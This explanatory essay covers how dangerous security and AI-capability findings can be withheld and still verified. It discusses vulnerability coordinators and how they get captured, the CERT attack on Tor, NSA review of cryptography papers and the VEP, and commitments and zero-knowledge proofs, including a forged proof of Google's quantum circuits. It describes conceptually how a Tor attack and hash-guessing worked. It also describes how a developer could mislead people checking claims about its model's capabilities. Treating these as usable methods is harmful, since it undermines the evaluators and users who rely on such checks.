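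It might be easier to charge those who create the work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that duplicate reports of AI-found bugs had made the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised money to help open-source projects cope, but they can stop paying whenever they like. A compulsory fee for each report would be more dependable and would discourage careless reports, but it would also give an honest finder a reason to publish the flaw immediately or sell it to a broker.

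State funding solves the free-rider problem within one country, because taxpayers can't opt out. The CVE program's near-lapse is the best argument against relying on state funding, since everyone who used the catalogue depended on one agency renewing one contract. Several governments could share the cost, but each would be tempted to let the others pay, like the two companies.

A coordinator could also sell early access, the one benefit it can withhold from those who don't pay. ZDI's parent company does something similar when it protects its own customers before the patch arrives. OpenSSL's policy after Heartbleed ruled out selling patches in advance, though in 2020 the project began allowing early notice to companies it had a commercial relationship with.

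Selling early access might affect a coordinator's independence. It also lets the coordinator earn more by adding recipients and gives it a reason to favor longer embargoes. More recipients and longer embargoes both make leaks more likely. At the weekly leak rate of 0.5% per recipient assumed earlier, going from 20 recipients to 40 raises the chance of a leak during a four-week embargo from 33% to 55%. Paying customers would have had some time to prepare, so most of the harm from a leak would fall on people who couldn't afford early access.

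## Can an intermediary stay independent of its funders and sources?

A coordinator that sells early access can end up serving its customers instead of the public. Capture can also happen in other ways, and it seldom requires dishonesty.

Money is the most familiar threat to an intermediary's independence. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer will hesitate to announce that the developer's claim is false. A single fee, such as the $16,000 that CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits, is easier to risk. An intermediary may also depend on its source for access, as outside evaluators of AI models depend on AI companies, and may soften a finding to keep that access. A non-disclosure agreement can stop even a determined intermediary from publishing what it found. Finally, an intermediary's sponsor may want to use the secret, for instance to spy on people through a software flaw.

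Fees and access give an intermediary a reason to endorse whatever its source claims. But a sponsor that wants to exploit a flaw would rather keep it secret, which puts the intermediary under pressure to play down the danger or say nothing.

### CERT and the attack on Tor

The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by passing each user's traffic through a chain of computers called relays. The first relay reveals the user's internet address to its operator, but not what the user is looking for. On January 30, 2014, about 115 new relays joined the network.

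Some of the new relays acted as directories for hidden services, which are websites whose location Tor also conceals. When a user looked up a site, the directory relay sent the site's name back along the chain, encoded as a pattern of two kinds of data packet. If the attackers also ran the user's first relay, they could match the name to the user's address. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014) put the new relays at about 6.4% of the network's first-relay capacity. The attackers probably couldn't see which pages anyone read. But the attack also exposed users to anyone else who ran a first relay, since they could have decoded the pattern too.

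The attackers appeared to be researchers at CERT, the division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that includes CERT/CC. Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014), by the computer scientist Ed Felten, gives the dates. Between February 18 and April 4, two researchers proposed a talk at the Black Hat conference about identifying Tor users. The Tor Project, which develops the software, heard about the work that spring and asked for details. The researchers declined, but gave a few hints in late June. On July 4 the Tor Project found and removed the attackers' relays, 155 days after they had appeared. CERT/CC's policy was to give vendors 45 days' notice before publishing a flaw.

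Black Hat canceled the talk on July 21, saying the university and the institute had not approved the material for release. The Tor Project wrote in *On the recent Black Hat 2014 Talk Cancellation* (2014) that it had not asked for the cancellation and had seen some of the material only informally. Felten pointed out that CERT existed to prevent attacks, tell vendors about flaws and eventually inform the public, and that its staff seemed to have done the opposite of all three.

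In November 2015, the Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* alleged that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for the attack. The Tor Project's only stated basis for the figure was that it had "been told." A February 2016 court order, reported in Motherboard's *Carnegie Mellon University Attacked Tor, Was Subpoenaed by Feds*, gave a different account. The order came in the case of Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run the online drug market Silk Road 2.0. It confirmed that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had recorded Farrell's IP address while running relays on Tor, that the Defense Department had funded the research, and that law enforcement had obtained the address with a subpoena.

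The judge refused to give Farrell's lawyers more information about contacts between the institute and law enforcement. When Motherboard asked how the FBI knew there was anything to subpoena, an FBI spokesperson referred the question to the university, which had nothing to add.

Carnegie Mellon University had given its own account three months earlier in its *Media Statement* (2015). The university complained of inaccurate reports, described part of CERT's mission as finding flaws "so that they may be corrected", and said that it complies with lawful subpoenas and "receives no funding for its compliance". The statement is consistent with the court order, but it doesn't mention Tor or the FBI, or explain why the researchers withheld the flaw from the people who could correct it.

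The alleged FBI payment remains unproven, and the court order points to the Defense Department as the funder. The conflict of interest exists whether or not the FBI paid, because the Defense Department sponsors the whole institute. A Software Engineering Institute press release announced a $1.73 billion renewal of its contract. So the organization that software makers trusted with their unfixed flaws also employed people who used an unfixed flaw against the public, with money from the same sponsor. Nobody has shown that CERT/CC's coordinators took part or that the Defense Department wanted users' names, but a vendor sending in a confidential report had no way to check either point.

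The subpoena is also worrying because it would have worked just as well against a completely independent institute. An intermediary can't promise to keep secret anything a court can order it to hand over. It can reduce the risk of forced disclosure by keeping less data. If the researchers had tested their method on a simulated network, or discarded the addresses immediately, they would have had nothing useful to give the FBI.

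The affair damaged CERT/CC's reputation, at least for a while. Schneier (2015), in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, wrote that it had lost its credibility as an "honest broker". A month later he added a correction saying that CERT/CC did disclose the flaw to Tor. He didn't say when or how fully, and the Tor Project's account of late and partial hints suggests the disclosure did not help much.

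Finders still went to CERT/CC afterwards, as Mathy Vanhoef did with the KRACK attack in 2017. They may have trusted it, or they may only have had nowhere better to go. In 2014, the Shostack + Friends Blog post *CERT, Tor, and Disclosure Coordination* argued that few people have both the technical and diplomatic skills the work requires. It also expressed doubt that any truly neutral party was left to employ them, now that governments were spending so much on cyberwar.

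### The NSA as a reviewer of academic papers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the American government's communications and breaks into those of foreign governments. Until the 1970s it had most of the country's advanced cryptography to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a history of the dispute, the NSA regarded the technique as classified but accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked it out without classified material.

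In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the professional society about to hold a conference on such work, warning that the papers might break arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. Its director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone. The conference went ahead, and nobody faced charges. Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily.

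The government had stronger legal power over patents. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device. Six months later the patent office ordered him to keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the scrambler should be classified. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

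Money also caused friction. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two research proposals would harm national security. It suggested that the applicants, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared that the work would end up classified. The foundation eventually funded both proposals.

Inman tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but it had no chance in Congress. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. None of them had sought a security clearance, which might have let them judge how much secrecy was necessary. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't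 make that judgment.

Instead they proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers when submitting them to a journal. The NSA would suggest changes or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore the result. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could be a first step toward a compulsory one.

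By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because journals were reviewing the manuscripts at the same time.

Accounts differ on how the arrangement ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Perhaps the procedure still existed in 1996 but few authors used it.

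The NSA reviewed papers with more restraint than Davida had feared. It seems to have helped the inventors of a zero-knowledge identification method escape a secrecy order, according to Privacy Ink's *Zero Knowledge*. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The field had a few dozen researchers who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, the agency had the expertise to understand them, and authors could refuse its advice.

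The NSA also reviewed papers for whether they would make its own work harder, which is not what a bank would ask. It might pass a paper that was wrong, or be worried by one that the bank needed to read.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used widely, shows how hard it was to interpret the NSA's advice. The NSA pressed IBM, which designed the standard, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made it 256 times easier to try them all. In 1979 Inman called the allegation that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs calls Inman's statements misleading, if not incorrect. But the National Research Council found that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have protected DES against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about. Outside experts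 could see that the key was short, but they couldn't tell whether the other changes strengthened or weakened the standard.

Suspicion of the NSA grew again in 2013, after revelations that it had deliberately weakened internet encryption. Associated Press' *NSA has long role as top US locksmith, lock-picker* (2013) reported that the US standards body had to reassure the public about the methods it had approved. This history also affects how much weight outsiders can give to the NSA's role in the code-breaking cases of 2026. The agency probably has the expertise to check such a result, but it also has a reason to want the weakness left unfixed.

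### When the government keeps a flaw for itself

The US government has a formal procedure for this conflict of interest, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When an agency discovers a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, the government uses the VEP to decide whether to disclose the flaw or keep it for hacking.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the steps. The agency describes the flaw to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board, which include the CIA, the NSA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. They have five days to reply, and they vote if they can't agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. Otherwise the board reconsiders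 every year, or within one business day if it learns that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process began in 2010, but agencies largely failed to follow it for the first three years. The government revealed its existence in 2014, while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed. A new charter in 2017 favored disclosure unless secrecy was an overriding need. The NSA acts as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, so an agency with a large interest in keeping software flaws secret also administers the process for deciding whether to disclose them.

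The published figures make it hard to tell whether the board really favors disclosure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new that year and 10 had previously been withheld, but it doesn't give the number still withheld. The government has said in the past that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The appendix is consistent with the government disclosing 90% of the new flaws and withholding about three, or disclosing half and withholding 29. According to the appendix, nobody collects figures on how many of the disclosed flaws were patched.

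Flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt from the board's review, though agencies still have to report these purchases to its chair. A seller will want such an agreement if it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers, and the exemption gives an agency that wants to keep the flaw a reason to agree.

EternalBlue, an NSA tool that broke into Windows computers through their file-sharing software, shows what can go wrong when an agency keeps a flaw secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers had begun leaking the agency's hacking tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The group published EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organizations hadn't installed it. Within weeks, two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, were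 spreading through the same flaw. The White House published its new charter on using and disclosing such flaws that November, a decision The Washington Times (2017) linked to growing concern about the loss of government hacking tools.

The NSA had strong reason to guard EternalBlue, since a leak would make it less useful, but most of the damage from the leak fell on other people. Suppose a flaw produces intelligence worth $30 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that criminals obtain it and do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so the public would be better off with a patch. An agency that counts all the intelligence but only a tenth of the damage would compare $30 million with $5 million and keep the flaw secret.

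In practice nobody knows the damage figure. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even vendors struggle to estimate the risk because they don't know how many other products contain their code. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret can therefore choose a low estimate, and nobody can prove it wrong.

### Paying for silence

Companies that offer bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws in their products, sometimes also pay the finder to stay silent, either until they patch the flaw or permanently. A temporary restriction is reasonable because it works like an ordinary embargo, but a permanent one is harder to defend. Suppose a company pays a finder $5,000 to stay silent and saves $200,000 by not fixing the flaw, while its customers lose $1 million to attackers. The finder and the company both gain, but the customers had no say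 in the agreement. Permanent silence also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a company that fixed all 50 reported flaws from one that fixed none.

An intermediary that accepts a clause letting an AI developer veto publication may do excellent work and still mislead people, because the public will hear about the claims that passed but not how many failed.

### How much a captured checker's word is worth

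Suppose a bank gives a developer's claim about a withheld capability a 50% chance of being true, and an honest checker confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, the checker would confirm 450 of the 500 true ones and 50 of the 500 false ones. Since 450 of the 500 confirmed claims are true, a confirmation raises the bank's estimate from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the checker is captured and confirms everything. On average, it then confirms 0.7 × 450 + 0.3 × 500 = 465 true claims and 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 500 = 185 false ones. A confirmation now raises the bank's belief only to 465/650, or about 72%.

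| Chance that the checker confirms everything | Belief after a confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Better technical skill would help little. If the checker never made a mistake when honest but still had a 30% chance of being captured, a confirmation would raise belief to 77%. With the original error rates and a 10% chance of capture, a confirmation would raise belief to 83%.

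The bank can also learn from the checker's record. If half of the claims it receives are true, an honest checker will confirm about half of them, and has only a 1 in 32 chance of confirming five in a row. After five confirmations and no refusals, the chance that this checker is captured rises from 30% to 93%. That estimate would be too high if the checker's clients bring it only true claims, since an honest checker would then confirm five in a row 59% of the time. A single refusal would show that the checker isn't captured, because a captured checker in this example confirms everything.

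A second opinion is valuable only if the two checkers are unlikely to be captured together. If each has a separate 30% chance of capture and both confirm the claim, the bank's belief rises to 86%. If they share a sponsor, so that either both are captured or neither is, it rises to 74%, barely more than with one checker.

An intelligence agency may be biased in the other direction, in which case the bank can take its warnings more seriously than its reassurances. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agency dismisses every claim because it wants to exploit the weakness itself. If it denies the danger, the bank's belief should fall from 50% to about 28%, compared with 10% after a denial from an honest checker. If it confirms the danger, the bank's belief should rise to the full 90%, because an agency that dismisses every claim would never confirm one.

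Silence clauses can weaken a confirmation even when every checker is honest. Suppose a developer hires three checkers under agreements that let it suppress their findings, then publishes one confirmation if it gets any. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will confirm a false claim 27% of the time. A bank that initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be true, and knew about the arrangement, should raise its estimate to 79% after seeing the confirmation. If it didn't know about the other two checkers, it would wrongly raise its estimate to 90%.

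## Can a developer prove a claim without a trusted third party?

If a bank could check a developer's claim itself without learning the secret, it wouldn't have to worry about whether an intermediary had been captured. Some claims can be checked this way, most simply by giving the developer a problem to solve.

### Challenge problems

Suppose a developer says its model can factor the very large numbers that RSA encryption depends on. A bank can test this by multiplying two secret primes and sending the developer the product. If the developer sends back the primes, the bank can confirm them with one multiplication. The answer doesn't reveal the method, and the bank doesn't need an expert to confirm the result.

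Someone other than the developer must choose the number to be factored, because the developer could multiply two primes itself and then pretend to have factored the result. A relying party that doesn't choose the number itself has to trust whoever does. If ten organizations each supply a number, the developer would need help from all ten to fake every answer.

A correct answer to a challenge shows that the developer can do the task, but not how few resources it needs. A deadline limits the developer's time but not the number of chips it uses. A challenge also works only if the answer is harmless and easy to check.

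*Hashmarks* (2023) adapts the idea to dangerous knowledge. Experts write questions and publish them with only a hash of each answer. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies and looks for matches. Readers can't look up the answers, but they can guess them. If a question has 10,000 plausible answers and each hash takes a second to compute, one computer can try them all in under three hours. The model's reply must also match the expert's answer exactly, which rules out most questions that need an explanation.

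### Commitments

A commitment is the published hash of a secret text. It works because nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from a good hash, or to find a second text with the same hash, but it doesn't show that the text is true.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published hashes of some reports and attack programs instead of the files themselves in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The files covered web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a phone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They conceded in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the files' contents and that the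 files "could be empty".

For flaws that Anthropic had reported by April 7, the 135 days ended on August 20. In July, Anthropic still listed hashes from the April post without links to the documents. It is unclear whether it has since published the documents behind those hashes.

Anthropic has opened others. It keeps a separate, much larger ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. On that date, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to software maintainers and 629 patched. After a flaw's disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes a file with its location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the ledger.

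About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had opened only 27 entries and that ten more had passed the company's 90-day deadline. By November, Anthropic had published more than 90 CVE records from the program, including one whose absence Garrity had criticized.

The commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so an outsider can be sure of a date only if someone outside the company saw the hash by then. A developer could also commit to 1,000 guesses and reveal only the ten that turned out to be right. Anthropic leaves withdrawn hashes on the list, so readers can count the entries it never revealed but can't see what was in them.

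A commitment can also reveal a secret if the text is easy to guess. In November 2026, Anthropic briefed some cryptographers on a forthcoming paper about quantum attacks on lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption meant to replace today's. One of the cryptographers, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of the AI models Gemini and Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be", according to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026).

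Someone can discover a hashed title by guessing, without breaking the hash function. If a title has 15 places with four likely words each, there are 4^15, or about a billion, possible titles. A computer that tries ten million a second can test them all in less than two minutes. A matching hash confirms the right guess, just as Matasano's blog post confirmed Halvar Flake's guess about the DNS flaw in 2008.

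Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until he revealed the title. With 128 random bits, DeBono would have had to try up to 2^128 strings for every possible title, far too many to search.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover makes a public *statement* and holds a *witness*, the secret information that shows the statement is true.

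Suppose the statement is that a certain map with 100 borders can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring countries have the same color. The witness is a coloring that works.

1. The prover swaps the three colors at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and publishes a separate commitment to each country's color.
2. The verifier picks one border.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the verifier checks that their colors differ.
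4. They repeat the process with a new random swap.

If the prover has no valid coloring, at least one border has the same color on both sides, and the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking it. The prover's chance of passing is therefore at most 0.99 for one round and at most 0.99^2000, about two in a billion, for 2,000 rounds. A proof has *soundness* if a false statement almost never passes.

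The verifier sees only two different colors in each round. The random swaps make every pair of colors equally likely, so the verifier could have made up the same results without the prover's help. The verifier therefore learns only that the coloring exists.

The prover can also do without a live verifier by using a hash of the commitments to choose the borders. This technique, the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, turns the exchange into one file that anyone can check.

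Newer software can prove that almost any program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can verify the result without learning whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

### Google's proof about elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. A user's public key is a point on a curve, which the user's software computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. An ordinary computer would take far too long to recover the secret number from the public key, but a large quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm.

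A team that finds a more efficient quantum attack can't demonstrate it by solving a challenge problem, because no quantum computer can run the attack yet. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* reports that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory.

On March 30, 2026, a team led by Google Quantum AI announced such an attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. A second version would need 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either version could run on fewer than half a million physical qubits, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The faster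 version would take about nine minutes if half of the computation were done in advance. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it is recorded.

The team withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government and didn't want to give attackers instructions. They also worried that an estimate without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they published a zero-knowledge proof.

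The proof covers only the most computationally demanding part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. The first statement is that the team has a circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The second is the same claim for a circuit with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. The witness for each statement is the circuit.

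Google wrote a program that takes the secret circuit and publishes its hash as a commitment. The program then uses the circuit's bytes to generate test inputs, runs the circuit on them and counts the gates. An ordinary computer can run the circuit because it uses only a restricted set of quantum operations. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the program ran and accepted the circuit.

A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes one random test with probability 0.99. It passes all 9,024 tests with probability 0.99^9024, which is about 2^−131, or four in 10^40.

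Google needed such a small number because a cheat could try repeatedly in private, changing one harmless detail of a bad circuit each time to get a new set of test inputs. Even someone who tried a trillion circuits a second for 14 billion years would have less than a one in a billion chance of success.

The tests are much worse at detecting rare errors. A circuit that is wrong on one input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time. This does not matter much here, since Shor's algorithm still works if a few of the additions are wrong.

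### What Google assumed

The figures for the whole attack come from an ordinary calculation outside the proof. The attack performs 28 point additions, and each also needs 3 × 2^16 = 196,608 gates to look up a point in a table. With the first circuit, the attack needs 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million Google announced. The lookup adds 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191.

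This calculation uses standard methods, but readers have to trust it or redo it. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* also objected that Google hadn't explained how errors build up over the 28 additions. If each addition were wrong on 1% of inputs and the errors were independent, about 75% of the values would go through all 28 without an error. The attack would fail more often, but the attacker could run it again.

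The estimates of physical qubits and running time also assume that engineers can keep error rates at about one in 1,000 across a machine far larger than any existing one. The proof's soundness assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers. The proof system uses elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge a proof, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge.

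Symbolic Software advised its clients to design new systems to resist quantum attacks anyway, because preparing too early takes some engineering work, while preparing too late could expose their keys. But it thought this kind of proof gives outsiders a weaker role than publication does, because they can check the claim Google chose but can't examine the circuit for mistakes or improvements.

### The forged proof

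On April 17 Trail of Bits, the firm that had vouched for the AMD flaws in 2018, published a proof that seemed to beat Google's. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and, absurdly, no Toffoli gates, but Google's original verification software accepted it.

The fault was in Google's program for checking circuits, not in the cryptography. The program assumed that the secret input was well formed. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found that an invalid instruction could perform a Toffoli operation without the program counting it. The program also allowed operations that erase information, which a quantum circuit can't do in that way. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates and would not have run on a quantum computer.

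Google had proved that its program accepted a circuit. Readers had taken this to mean that the circuit had the stated resource requirements, which followed only if the program had no exploitable bugs. For a little over two weeks, a dishonest team could have used the program's bugs to "prove" a result it didn't have.

Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version on April 15, two days before Trail of Bits announced the forgery. Their circuits had not changed, and the firm said the scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits had found the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it.

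Trail of Bits rightly concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. A hospital or a bank still needs somebody competent to inspect the checking program, but the inspectors never have to see the secret. A hundred firms could examine Google's program without any of them being able to leak the circuit. Showing the circuit itself to that many people would be a serious risk. Inspectors also don't depend on the developer for access, so they are harder for the developer to influence.

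### The rebuilt circuits

On June 1, 63 days after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The circuits use slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer gates, and Schrottenloher released the code.

Entries in ECDSA.Fail, a public contest, then improved on both. More than 100 participants and their AI agents submitted circuits to an automatic checker, and each could build on the others' published work. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by July 26 the best entry's score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, was just over 50% below that of Google's second circuit. The contest task was slightly easier than the full attack, so the table shows a version that they adapted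 to the full attack. The teams count resources somewhat differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| French rebuild, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| French rebuild, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Adapted from the contest | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

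Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, was not surprised. He explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney 2026) that the team had already published the main trick, a way to multiply using fewer qubits, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher combined the two papers, as anyone who read both could have done.

Gidney also gave three general reasons to expect such secrets to fail: announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and the announcement tells criminals or spies whom to threaten for the details. He called the benefits of the proof negligible and wrote, "We should just publish openly." Two months earlier, Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to follow Google's example.

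Ivezic (2026) agreed in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that the secrecy had failed, and argued that the open circuits gave security teams the evidence they had needed since March. Trail of Bits said that without seeing the circuit it couldn't judge whether secrecy was justified, but that a proof is no substitute for eventually publishing the details.

Gidney is probably right about this case. Keeping an attack secret for two months achieves almost nothing if it needs a machine nobody has built, because the details will be public long before anyone can use them. But two months could be very valuable if the attack works on today's computers and vendors can fix the flaw in six weeks. The proof also served its main purpose once Google had fixed the program. Schrottenloher's circuits are good independent evidence that the figures were achievable.

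Two of Gidney's objections apply equally to a trusted intermediary. If CIRG's cryptographers confirm that an attack exists, other researchers learn that it is worth looking for, and spies learn who has seen it. Hiding the method can't prevent either problem, because the announcement causes both.

### Which claims a proof can cover

A zero-knowledge proof needs a witness that fits in a computer file and a program that can check it. Factoring meets both conditions, since the witness is a pair of primes and the program multiplies them. Google's circuit also meets them, though the checking program was complicated enough to contain serious bugs. A developer could also prove that it has an attack on a piece of software by having the program run the attack against a simulated computer. Babbush and colleagues note that earlier researchers had tried this with publicly known flaws.

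Claims about *uplift*, meaning how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, are hard to prove without a trusted third party because the evidence is about people. In the laboratory trial, four of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks. The researchers could have sealed the results in a file and proved that they had calculated the 5.2% completion rate correctly, but not that the 77 people existed, that they were novices or that anyone had watched them work. A laboratory could add a digital signature to the file, but then the reader would be trusting the laboratory.

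Biology has the same difficulty even without human subjects. If a model designs a dangerous virus, no program can reliably determine whether the virus would spread. Someone would have to make it to find out, which might be illegal and extremely dangerous. A test like the one in *Hashmarks* can show that a model knows facts that experts already know, but not that it has discovered something new.

Autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help, is an intermediate case. A developer could prove that a model finished a task in a simulated company network, because a program can check whether the model reached the goal. But the proof wouldn't show whether the simulation resembles a real network with staff who notice odd behavior, and people would still disagree about that.

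None of these methods can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a developer can prove only the results it got with the prompts and tools it tried.

### Proofs about model runs

Google's method would also let an AI developer prove that it has an attack, but not that a model found it. This may be enough for a bank, since an attack on its encryption is equally dangerous whoever discovered it. But a regulator deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know whether the model or the company's researchers found the attack.

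In principle, the developer could also commit to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and then prove that this model produced this attack from a given prompt. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required because, as Trail of Bits notes, the prover has to account for every step of the program. Google's proof covered a computation of several billion steps.

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, and a long research task with a million tokens takes 2 × 10^17, tens of millions of times the number of steps in Google's proof. Specialized methods can reduce the work, for instance by checking a whole matrix multiplication at once, and developers have built software that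 does this for neural networks. But if proving a run still cost 10,000 times as much as the run itself, a $10 answer would cost $100,000 to prove, and a $10,000 research run would cost $100 million.

The proof could also be misleading. A developer might train the model on the attack beforehand, or put most of the solution in the prompt and keep the prompt secret. It might run the model 1,000 times and prove only the one success. Google's method of generating the tests from the committed secret can prevent some of this. The developer would commit to the weights first and then use the hash to choose the problems, so it couldn't train the model on the answers. This works for problems a computer can generate in large numbers, such as finding keys for a weakened cipher. It doesn't work for a single discovery, such as a new attack on a widely used algorithm, because there is only one such problem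 and the developer already knows the answer.

Spot checks would take much less computation. The developer could commit to a complete log of the run, and someone else could rerun a random 1% of the steps to see whether the results match the log. If the developer had faked 5% of the steps, checking 100 random ones would catch at least one fake more than 99% of the time. But whoever reran the steps would need the weights and parts of the log, and would have to keep them secret.

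## What happened when AI laboratories held back code-breaking results in 2026?

In late 2026, AI developers held back two unrelated sets of code-breaking results. The first was Anthropic's theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind much of the encryption that will replace today's. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and published the papers two weeks later. The second was a set of weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in encryption people use now. The companies told the US government about these weaknesses but have not published how they work.

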